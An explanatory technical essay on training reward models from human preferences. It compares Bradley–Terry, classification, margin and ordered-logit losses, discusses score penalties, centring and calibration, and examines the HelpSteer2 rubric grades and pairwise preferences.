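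The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, then measured how much the golden score improved over the language model's ordinary responses. This measure depends only on how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, and mainly on which responses it ranks highest.

With 40,000 pairs and the default β of 1, at which 28% to 30% of the labels were wrong, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network. At the same β, they also did better with fewer pairs and improved more steadily as pairs were added. They kept their advantage at error rates up to 38%. When 14% or fewer of the labels were wrong, the Bradley–Terry network was level or ahead, and Sun and colleagues put it clearly ahead below 10%. They show the gaps only in plots, without giving numbers, so readers can rank the methods in each condition but can't estimate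 how much a developer would gain by switching.

The crossover lies at an error rate somewhere between 14% and 28%. The researchers ran no tests between those rates, and real annotators may well fall there. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers disagreed 37% of the time. If all of that disagreement came from independent mistakes, and both groups made them at the same rate, that rate would be about 25%, though some of the disagreement surely reflects different tastes.

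The simulated annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(β(g_1 − g_2)), where g is the golden score. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with scores βg, so a violation of the Bradley–Terry assumption cannot explain why the classifiers did better on noisy labels.

Sun and colleagues attribute the classifier's advantage to its simpler target. A response's average chance of winning varies less than its chance against particular opponents, so they expect it to be easier to learn. This explanation is incomplete because both methods learn from the same wins and losses, and the classifier has to treat any variation that comes from the opponents as noise, which makes its labels noisier relative to its target.

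Overfitting may also have affected the results. The networks trained for up to 30 passes through the data, stopping early if they no longer improved, whereas developers of chat assistants typically stop after one pass. The researchers deliberately used the same untuned settings for both losses, although they expected tuning to improve the results. A stronger regularisation penalty on the Bradley–Terry network might therefore move the crossover.

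### Comparing answers to different questions

Neither loss requires the two responses to share a prompt, so Sun and colleagues also paired responses at random across the whole dataset. With 40,000 pairs and β = 1, these cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs on both datasets, for all six language models and under both losses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the work, reports the same advantage on two more sets of prompts, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

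This is because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and the simulated annotator makes fewer mistakes on larger differences. In an example from the longer version, the scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal curve. If their variance is 1 and β is 1, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average scores also have a variance of 1, the accuracy on cross-prompt pairs is 72.5%.

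Two artificial ways of choosing pairs support this explanation. In the first, the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt, which were nearly equal in quality. Reward models trained on these same-prompt pairs often failed to improve on ordinary responses, while cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. In the second, they paired the best and worst of the ten, and cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs had about the same average quality gap as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that much of the effort in ordinary data collection goes into pairs that are hard to tell apart.

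This is good evidence that clearer pairs help, but weaker evidence that people should compare answers to different questions. The simulated annotator compares answers by subtracting two scores, with the same β whether or not the prompts match. A person comparing a limerick with a tax answer might be far less reliable. It is also unclear what a cross-prompt label means here. If the golden reward model was trained only on same-prompt pairs, as most are, its training labels did not determine how its scores should compare across prompts. The new models would then have partly learned its arbitrary offsets between prompts.

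### When no score fits

Real preferences can contain loops that no set of scores reproduces. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training finds in that case. For each pair, let p be the share of people who prefer the first response, q the share that the model predicts, and w how often the dataset contains that pair. They show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

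C + Σ w · [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where C doesn't depend on the scores. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Training thus finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real preferences on average, and the pairs that occur most often count most.

So the scores depend on which pairs someone chose to compare, even if nobody's preferences change. Recall the example in which 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. These are the fitted results when annotators compare A with C more or less often:

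| Comparisons of A with C, for every 20 of each other pair | Score of A minus score of C | Predicted: A over B | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 72% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 62% | 73% |
| 200 | 0.49 | 56% | 62% |
| Actual preferences | | 75% | 60% |

How often each pair is compared can even determine which response ranks first. In Xing's case, B got the highest score from 100 comparisons per pair, although most people preferred A to B. If annotators compared A with B more than 140 times and left the other two pairs at 100, A would rank first. The classifier, which uses win rates, would also switch to ranking A first at that point. Order consistency assumes that there is a true order for the scores to match. When preferences contain loops, the order that training produces depends partly on the sampling plan.

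Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation with 16 items. They trained some networks on preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and others on preferences altered so that they did not. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores were the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets of networks came close to those scores, but their predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data makes the scores more stable but does not remove the error caused by fitting the model to preferences that don't follow it.

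They also give a condition under which the misfit can't arise. If winners and losers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model, a Bradley–Terry score always fits, and it equals

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

the log of how much more often the response turns up among winners than among losers. This is also the best possible logit for a classifier that separates winners from losers, so on such data the two losses aim at the same score and the classifier gives up nothing.

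Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between the winner and loser as a warning sign, for instance when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. But the two can be dependent even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, as in the experiment of Sun and colleagues, where both responses come from one source and the label then decides which is the winner.

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly a reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity, roughly, as how clearly the compared pairs distinguish two candidate scoring functions that would disagree on the responses of interest. Connectivity is zero if each response has its own free score and appears in only one comparison. If the score is instead a weighted sum of features, connectivity can be positive even when no response appears twice, which helps explain why reward models can learn from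 such sparse data.

To test the idea on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain many safety comparisons, had low connectivity to the test set, and the models trained on them were right on 74% and 75% of pairs. SHP had the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger score differences. Four datasets can't establish a general rule, and UltraFeedback's training data had the advantage of matching the test, but the 8-point spread in accuracy shows how much the choice of training pairs can matter.

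### Reading the scores as probabilities

Order consistency is not enough for this purpose. Doubling every score doesn't change the order of the responses or which ones best-of-500 picks, but it raises a predicted preference of 73% to 88%. Sun and colleagues consider accurate probabilities unnecessary for choosing among responses, and the longer version of their paper describes them as a potentially harder target. Their measure of success doesn't depend on how accurate the probabilities are, so the classifiers' wins on noisy labels don't show that they would also be better calibrated. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to predict pairwise probabilities directly, and the calibration test by Bai and colleagues showed that those probabilities can be close to accurate.

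If a reward model ranks responses correctly but its scores don't give accurate probabilities, a developer can still obtain them by collecting new judgments and fitting a monotone map, a function that converts scores to observed frequencies without reversing their order. The map can correct a stretched scale but not a wrong order. Because it gives a score of 2 the same probability on every prompt, the order also has to hold across prompts. Best-of-500 doesn't test this, since it only compares responses to the same prompt.

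The classification loss has a disadvantage for predicting acceptance when both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Half of the responses to each prompt are then winners, so training pulls the typical response to every prompt towards a score of zero. A map from these scores to acceptance would give similar probabilities to a typical answer on a prompt that the language model handles well and a typical answer on one where it always fails. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't pull the typical scores for different prompts together in this way.

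## Penalties that keep scores finite and centred

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss doesn't fix their level. If no labels contradict each other, it also doesn't keep the scores finite, because larger score differences always lower it further. Developers can solve both problems by adding a penalty to the loss. What the scores then mean depends on which quantity they penalise and how strongly.

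### Why the scores run away

Suppose annotators compare A with B three times and choose A every time. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the loss is 3 log(1 + e^(−d)), which is 2.08 at d = 0, 0.02 at d = 5 and 0.0001 at d = 10. Every increase in d lowers the loss, so no finite value of d minimises it. As d goes to infinity, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B falls to zero.

Training on a whole dataset also pushes scores apart without limit if some scoring function orders every pair correctly, because doubling all its scores doubles every margin and lowers every pair's loss. A contradictory label can stop this. But if each response has its own fitted score, the scores still diverge whenever the responses can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison against the other.

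Preference data often meet this condition because most pairs have a single label. If 70% of people would choose A and the dataset records one person's choice, the pair looks unanimous. A reward model can't set each response's score independently, but it can still fit many arbitrary labels. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the last layer alone can match any labels on 4,096 pairs, as long as no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others. Training the rest of the network gives the model far more freedom to fit the labels.

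In practice, scores stay finite because training stops. When the preferred response scores higher by a large amount d, the gradient on its score has magnitude about e^(−d), so under plain gradient descent each further point of difference takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. A single pass through the data therefore leaves the scores at a moderate size, but that size depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps, which are unrelated to anyone's preferences.

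### A penalty as a prior belief

An L2 penalty on the scores gives the loss a finite minimum. For A and B, add

(λ/2)(r_A² + r_B²),

where λ sets the strength. The logistic loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the penalty alone decides their sum, and it is smallest when r_A = d/2 and r_B = −d/2. The penalty then equals λd²/4. If A won all n comparisons, the total is lowest where

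n(1 − σ(d)) = λd/2.

The left side is the push from the labels, which weakens as d grows, and the right side is the pull of the penalty, which strengthens. With λ = 1 they balance at these values:

| A's record against B | Score difference | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 3 of 3 | 1.29 | 78% |
| 30 of 30 | 2.96 | 95% |
| 300 of 300 | 4.82 | 99% |

Without the penalty, all four records would give an infinite difference. With it, thirty straight wins count for more than three, as they should.

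In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a belief, held before seeing any votes, that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Apart from a constant, the log of that distribution's density is the negative of the penalty, −λr²/2, so minimising the penalised loss finds the most probable scores given the votes and this prior. With λ = 1, the prior puts about 95% of score differences between −2.8 and 2.8, which corresponds to preference probabilities between 6% and 94%. A smaller λ is more suitable if many pairs are likely to be more lopsided than that.

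The interpretation of λ as a prior assumes that the losses on all comparisons are summed, but most training code averages them. The average loss over thirty wins is the same as over three, so a fixed λ would give a difference of 0.67 for both records. Dividing λ by the number of comparisons keeps the prior the same.

### Limiting the function through its weights

Developers more often penalise the network's weights. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), a paper on adding a reward output to a language model, explains that a penalty of (β/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, corresponds to a prior in which every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/β. It warns that if the network starts from a trained language model, pulling the weights towards zero can erase abilities the model already has. Penalising the distance from the pretrained weights avoids this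 problem.

A penalty on the weights limits how much scores can differ between responses with similar hidden states, while a penalty on the scores doesn't take that similarity into account. If the score is v·h, where v is the weight vector and h is the response's hidden state, two responses' scores can differ by at most the length of v times the distance between their hidden states. Keeping v short therefore forces responses with similar hidden states to get similar scores, even if every annotator prefers the same one.

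However, penalising v alone achieves little when the rest of the network can adapt. Halving v and doubling every hidden state leaves all scores unchanged but cuts the penalty on v to a quarter. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the lengths of hidden states spread far apart during training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They identify this spread as the main reason why reward models do poorly on unfamiliar data. They propose a penalty on the scores, a variant of one that researchers at Google had introduced for another purpose.

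### Centring the scores

Two score penalties look almost alike. One squares the sum of the two scores in a pair, λ(r_w + r_l)², and the other adds their squares, λ(r_w² + r_l²). Three pairs of scores show the difference:

| r_w and r_l | Difference | (r_w + r_l)² | r_w² + r_l² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 and −10 | 20 | 0 | 200 |

The squared sum is zero for any pair centred on zero, even one with scores 20 points apart. It fixes the centre and leaves the spread alone. Adding the squares does both, because

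r_w² + r_l² = ½(r_w + r_l)² + ½(r_w − r_l)².

So if the labels are unanimous, scores can still run away under the squared sum.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the squared sum penalty, now known as reward centring, to combine several reward models. Each model can add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, which distorts the median or minimum across models. Suppose three models give responses y and z the scores (11, 9), (−1, 1) and (−9, −11). Two of the three score y higher, but the median is −1 for y and 1 for z, so it ranks z first. Centring changes the scores to (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the median then ranks y first. A plain average ranks y first with or without centring, since the three constants add the same amount to both responses.

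For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, fine-tuning each of five pretrained networks five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet the top-scoring response of 16 differed more than half the time between two models with different pretraining, which is why the researchers wanted to combine models. Ensembles of five were more robust than single models but kept the errors that all five shared. Centring made the ensembles' medians and minima meaningful, but this doesn't imply that it makes an individual model more accurate. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, needed no centring.

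Others have since adopted the penalty for single reward models. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) used it with a coefficient of 0.01 to train reward models that judge whether a language model has called a software tool correctly. Both papers print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero. The correct formula subtracts the penalty from that objective or, equivalently, adds it to a loss.

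Di, Han and colleagues (2026) applied centring to a reward model for mathematical solutions in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. The model ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs, and its scores were spread widely enough that the researchers clipped them at −3.5 and 3.5 for later use. In one example, a correct solution scores 3.21 and an obviously bad one −3.13, which corresponds to a 99.8% preference. A wrong solution with plausible reasoning scores 3.34, higher than the correct one. Di and colleagues credit the penalty with separating good solutions from bad, but their plot shows only the model trained with it, and a penalty on the sum of two scores gives no direct reason to expect a wider gap between them.

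There is evidence that centring doesn't improve ranking. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and then left the penalty out of its standard recipe. This is expected because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the results of a ranking benchmark.

Centring does affect what a single score means. Like the classification loss of Sun and colleagues, it pulls the score of a typical response to every prompt towards zero. A network trained on comparisons alone might learn, by generalising from other prompts, to give lower scores to useless answers to a hard question, and the penalty works against that.

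The centring penalty also affects the spread of scores, as well as their centre, when a response appears in several pairs. If three responses to a prompt score 2, 0 and −2, their average is zero, but the three pairs sum to 2, 0 and −2, so the penalty is 8λ. It is zero only if all three scores are zero. Centring therefore also shrinks the differences between scores when the pairs come from rankings.

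### Centring a whole batch

The variant that Hong and colleagues propose, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, squares the average of all the scores in a training batch instead of treating each pair separately. Call the midpoint of a pair's two scores m. If a batch contains B randomly chosen pairs, the penalty has the expected value

λ(μ² + Var(m)/B),

where μ is the average midpoint over the whole dataset and Var(m) is the variance of the midpoints. With one pair per batch this is ordinary centring, apart from a factor of 4. With 64 pairs, the pull that evens out the levels of different prompts is 64 times weaker, while the pull on the overall average stays the same. The batch version thus mainly fixes one constant for the dataset and leaves the network freer to score some prompts higher than others.

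To test the penalty, they used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and measured accuracy on four sets of new pairs. The prompts were either familiar or new, and the responses came either from the language models that had written the training responses or from different ones. The penalty improved robustness in all four settings. With stronger base models and better data, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, was more than 5% higher than with the plain loss. A policy trained against the regularised model wrote answers that were 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, rose by 7%.

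The results are better supported than Hong and colleagues' explanation that the penalty restrains extreme scores. The gradient of the squared batch mean is the same for every score, so the penalty pushes an outlier no harder than any other score, and a batch containing 20 and −20 can have zero penalty. The penalty can therefore affect the spread only indirectly, through the weights that all scores share. It may stop the last layer from using a component common to all the hidden states, which would remove one way for the lengths of those states to affect the scores.

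### Graded preferences and their thresholds

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response is. Meta's researchers turned such grades into margins that they chose by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the corresponding numbers with an ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for ordered categories. The grades run from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Six thresholds cut the line of score differences into seven intervals, one for each grade. In the version that worked best, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones, so the model learns only three numbers, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃. For k = 1, 2 or 3,

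P(grade is k or higher) = σ(d − ζ_k).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the score difference is 1. The model then predicts "significantly better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24%, "about equal" 20%, and a preference for the other response 18%. With a single threshold at zero and no ties, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Learning the thresholds creates another way for the scores to grow without limit. In the example, the difference of 1 lies in the interval for "slightly better", and the model gives that grade a probability of 24%. Doubling the scores and thresholds together raises this to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimises it.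 They therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss.

The researchers tested the penalty by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with seven-level grades. With λ = 0, the thresholds and scores grew throughout training, and the outermost thresholds grew fastest. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds settled slowly, holding steady for a while and then jumping to new values. The scores were unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers didn't use models saved during them. With λ = 1, the thresholds converged within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, preferred responses in held-out pairs scored between about 0 and 2, and the others between about −1 and −2. In a wider search, λ values from 0.1 to 5 worked best, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. Weight decay on the network brought no improvement.

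They also state that the penalty ensures a finite solution, but this holds only for grades with a threshold on each side. A pair graded +3 has no upper threshold, so a larger score difference always lowers its loss, even if the thresholds don't move. A flexible enough network could still increase the score difference in those pairs without limit. The scores stayed bounded in these runs probably because all pairs share one network and training ended after eight passes.

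The gains in ranking were uneven. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, comparing their methods with hand-set margins and two other heuristics. The symmetric ordered logit model had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 cases. On the RewardBench benchmark, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for the plain Bradley–Terry model. When it was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the plain model.

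That last comparison is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would also bring its average error down to 0.5, with the same 433 mistakes. To test whether the smaller differences are better calibrated, we also have to check the correct predictions, since a model that gives small score differences on every pair will give them on its errors too. The fall in the number of errors doesn't have this problem.

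A bounded scale doesn't prevent overfitting either. The ordered logit model predicted the exact grade for 60% of its training pairs in HelpSteer2, a related dataset, but for only 30% of the 448 test pairs. The researchers also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the heuristics, and the best of these got 16% of the test grades right, barely above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven grades. They conclude that thresholds have to be learned together with the scores. However, they fitted the later thresholds on the models' own training pairs, where overfitting exaggerates the score differences, so thresholds fitted to fresh pairs might have done considerably better.

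### Soft labels and ties

Another way to keep scores finite is to change the labels. If the label p gives the share of annotators who chose A, the loss on the pair becomes

L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

With a soft label p, the cross-entropy loss has slope σ(d) − p in the score difference d, so the loss is lowest when d = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a label of 0.8, the best difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss there is about 0.50, and pushing the scores further apart raises it. The best difference is infinite only when the label is exactly 0 or 1.

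A soft label such as 0.8 can come from annotators' votes or from a rule the developer sets. If eight of ten annotators chose A, the label is the observed share of votes, and the loss is the average over those ten votes. One rule-based scheme, which Afsharrad and colleagues used for comparison, turns four grades of preference into labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to score differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These differences are finite, but the developer chose them. If annotators would agree 99% of the time on pairs marked "significantly better", a model trained on a label of 0.95 will be under-confident about those pairs, however much data it is trained on.

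Unlike Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, a soft label sets a finite target for the score difference when all of a pair's labels agree, but it does not specifically handle labelling mistakes.

Labelling a tie 0.5 lets the same loss use it and pulls the two scores together. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) used such labels to teach robots when a feature of the situation stops mattering. For example, when a stove is off, a person can mark a state with the robot's arm near it as equivalent to one with the arm far away. Choices between unequal states can't convey this as directly. The researchers weighted tied pairs separately in the loss, so a developer can set how much ties count relative to choices.

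Counting a tie as half a win loses information. Six wins and four ties give A the same total as eight wins and two losses, so both records lead to a score difference of 1.39, although A never lost in the first. The ordered logit model distinguishes the two records because it also predicts how often ties occur. Neither method shows whether the annotator thought tied responses were both good or both bad.

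### Priors on the preference itself

Soft labels also connect the penalties to a different kind of prior. If we add one imaginary win for each side to A's three straight wins, A's record becomes 4 of 5, or 80%, and the score difference is ln 4, about 1.39. Thirty straight wins become 31 of 32, or 97%, with a difference of 3.43. The Gaussian prior gave slightly lower differences, 1.29 and 2.96. Adding imaginary votes amounts to using a Beta prior, which belongs to a standard family of distributions for an unknown probability. One vote for each side gives the uniform distribution, under which every preference probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand.

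Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, build this prior into a neural network. Their reward model reads a few example preference pairs along with the prompt, so that a user can show it which standard to apply. It gives each response a utility, which works like an ordinary score, and a second number for confidence. Together, the two responses' numbers define a Beta distribution over the preference probability. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded choice and adds λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform prior. If the network could set its outputs freely for each pair, the best prediction would be

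μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

With λ = 1, the predicted probability is 2/3, the same as for one real win plus one imaginary win for each side. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, the same as for ten real wins plus one imaginary win for each side. A single label therefore counts as 1/λ wins, and the prediction never reaches 100%.

To test the penalty, they reversed some of the example pairs and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. If 30% of the examples were reversed, the model should follow the reversed preference on 30% of the new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two percentages was 25 points without the penalty, 14 with a fixed penalty, and 10 with a penalty that weakened as the number of examples grew. This is an unusual sense of calibration, because the test uses the model's choices rather than its predicted probabilities. A model that correctly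 gave every pair a 70% chance in the original direction would always choose that direction and score badly on this test.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes another Bayesian design, which builds the score from a sparse set of non-negative components. In the paper's tests on the hardest part of RM-Bench, this design reduced the correlation between a response's score and its length from 0.49 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the model relied less on length as a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match people's choices.

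### How much to shrink

All these penalties and priors trade one error for another. The next table applies the penalty (λ/2)(r_A² + r_B²) to A's three wins out of three and to a longer record of nine wins out of ten:

| λ | 3 wins of 3 | 9 wins of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 78% | 82% |
| 10 | 56% | 63% |

If 90% of people prefer A, a model trained without a penalty is far over-confident after three wins, and one trained with λ = 10 is still far under-confident after ten comparisons. With λ = 1, the prediction is much closer but still too low after either three wins or ten comparisons, and more comparisons would bring it nearer to 90%. Developers can choose λ by the logistic loss on held-out pairs, which is higher for both over-confident and under-confident predictions. Accuracy is a poor guide in this example because every finite λ above zero ranks A first.

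A well-chosen λ can make the predicted preferences trustworthy, but it can't turn the scores into acceptance probabilities. With λ = 1, three straight wins for A over B give A a score of 0.65 and B a score of −0.65, which σ maps to 66% and 34%. These percentages depend on the scores' midpoint, which the penalty set at zero. A prior centred on 5 would have fitted the same votes with both scores 5 points higher.

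## HelpSteer2: the same responses graded on a rubric and compared in pairs

A penalty that sets the zero point of the scores can't make zero stand for any particular level of quality. That requires someone to judge responses one at a time against written criteria, known as a rubric. NVIDIA released both rubric grades and pairwise comparisons for the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) provides the grades, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) adds the comparisons, which the annotators made straight after grading.

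### Five grades for each response

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95% of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and most of the responses come from NVIDIA's own language models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States graded the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The guidelines describe every level, and the table paraphrases three of them:

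| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless, misses what the user wanted | Partly helpful, misses the overall goal | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Completely wrong, or task not attempted | A mix of correct and incorrect | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or inconsistent | Perfectly clear and consistent |
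| Complexity | Anyone can understand it | Needs a high-school education | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average length for the request | Lengthy or very detailed for the request |

Complexity and verbosity are descriptions of a response, not measures of its quality, so a higher grade is not necessarily better. In one example from the guidelines, the answer "No" to a yes-or-no question gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3.

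Three people graded each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three grades that agreed best and dropped the prompt if even those differed by more than 2. They and the company that managed the annotators discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data.

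### Seven choices for each pair

After grading, the annotators could mark either response as slightly better, better or much better, or declare that neither was valid, but they could not declare a tie. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" is for differences in style and taste between responses that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when, for instance, one response is correct and the other isn't. "Better" covers the cases in between, such as a good response against an acceptable one, or a flawed response against a useless one. The strength therefore gives some of the same information as the rubric about the gap between two responses, but doesn't show how good either of them is.

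The option "neither response is valid" comes closest to a judgment about acceptance. The guidelines illustrate it with two answers that give the wrong time in Singapore. The researchers excluded these annotations, so a preference model never learns from them. The graded data can still include two useless answers, each with a grade of 0.

For each pair of responses, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences among the remaining annotations and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three preferences differed by more than 2 points and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

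Agreement on the final preferences was 0.88, higher than for the helpfulness grades, but this is weak evidence that comparing is more reliable than grading. Before filtering, it was only 0.49. The filter was also stricter for preferences, because 2 points is half the range of the grades but only a third of the range from −3 to 3. Removing the near-ties raised agreement further.

### Four losses

The regression model learns from the grades. If g is the average grade that a response received, the loss is the squared error

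L = (r(x, y) − g)².

With five attributes, the last layer has five outputs and the loss combines five such errors. The best output equals the expected grade, so it is always finite. The grades also fix the level of the scores, as the labels of an outcome reward model do.

For the comparisons, let m be the strength of preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues tested three losses:

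Plain Bradley–Terry: L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Required margin: L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

Scaled: L = −m log σ(r_w − r_l).

Meta used the second loss for Llama 2, and the third was new. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as putting the pair into the dataset three times. The next table compares the losses on one pair that annotators marked "much better". The push is the size of the gradient on each score.

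| Lead of the preferred response | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Push with margin | Push with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

When the preferred response already leads by 3, the margin loss still pushes the scores apart at half its maximum force, while the scaled loss barely pushes them. When the preferred response trails by 3, the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss. This is because the margin changes the target gap between the scores, while scaling changes the pair's weight in the loss. The researchers add that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so the scaled loss gives less weight to the labels most likely to be wrong.

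Scaling the loss also distorts the probabilities implied by score differences less than adding a margin does. Suppose 75% of annotators mark A as much better than B, and 25% mark B as much better than A. The scaled loss multiplies both sides by 3, so the factor cancels and the predicted preference for A is the correct 75%. With the margin loss, it is 98%. Scaling does distort the prediction when annotators who prefer one response report stronger preferences than those who prefer the other. If the 25% mark B as only slightly better, A's side gets a weight of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and B's side gets 0.25, so the prediction for A rises to 90%.

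Even with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model trained on these data doesn't predict an individual annotator's choice. Each pair has one label that combines three people's choices, and the dataset excludes pairs on which those choices cancelled out. The model's probabilities therefore describe a panel's verdict on reasonably clear pairs, and would probably be over-confident as predictions of one person's choice.

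### Results

The researchers trained all their models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Regression on all five attributes reached 92.4%, and regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%. For the preference losses, they also tried starting from the trained helpfulness model:

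| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Required margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on preferences scored almost the same. Starting from the regression model improved results with all three preference losses, but only the model trained with the scaled loss then did better than regression alone. The researchers raised that model's score to 94.1% by extrapolation, which means moving its weights about one and a half times as far from the regression model as training had moved them.

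Two further experiments help to explain the gain. In one, the researchers turned the grades into pairs, treating the response with the higher helpfulness grade as preferred, and trained the regression model on these instead of the real comparisons. It reached 92.9%, no better than before this training, so the improvement seems to come from information in the comparisons that the grades lack. In the other, they reversed the order, training a preference model first and then using regression to train it on the grades. It reached 92.2%, below regression alone. They attribute this to the preference model's scores, which lie so far outside the grades' range of 0 to 4 that regression starts with very large errors.

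These differences are small for a test of 2,985 items, where the sampling error of a single result is about half a percentage point, though it is less for a comparison of two models on the same items. The researchers also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which favours versions that scored well by chance. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the best model without extrapolation fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. However, the scaled loss beat the plain one from both starting points, by 1.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

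### What each label supplies

Each grade has a stated meaning. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt, so a developer can use the regression model to filter responses by a fixed threshold. *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends the regression model for such filtering and advises using Bradley–Terry scores only to rank responses to the same prompt.

Some annotators grade more strictly than others. *HelpSteer2* had annotators grade both responses to a prompt one after the other, which makes the difference between the two grades more reliable by adding some of the benefit of comparison. But annotators grading different prompts may still differ in strictness, so a predicted 4 on one prompt can be taken as better than a predicted 2 on another only if training averages out those differences.

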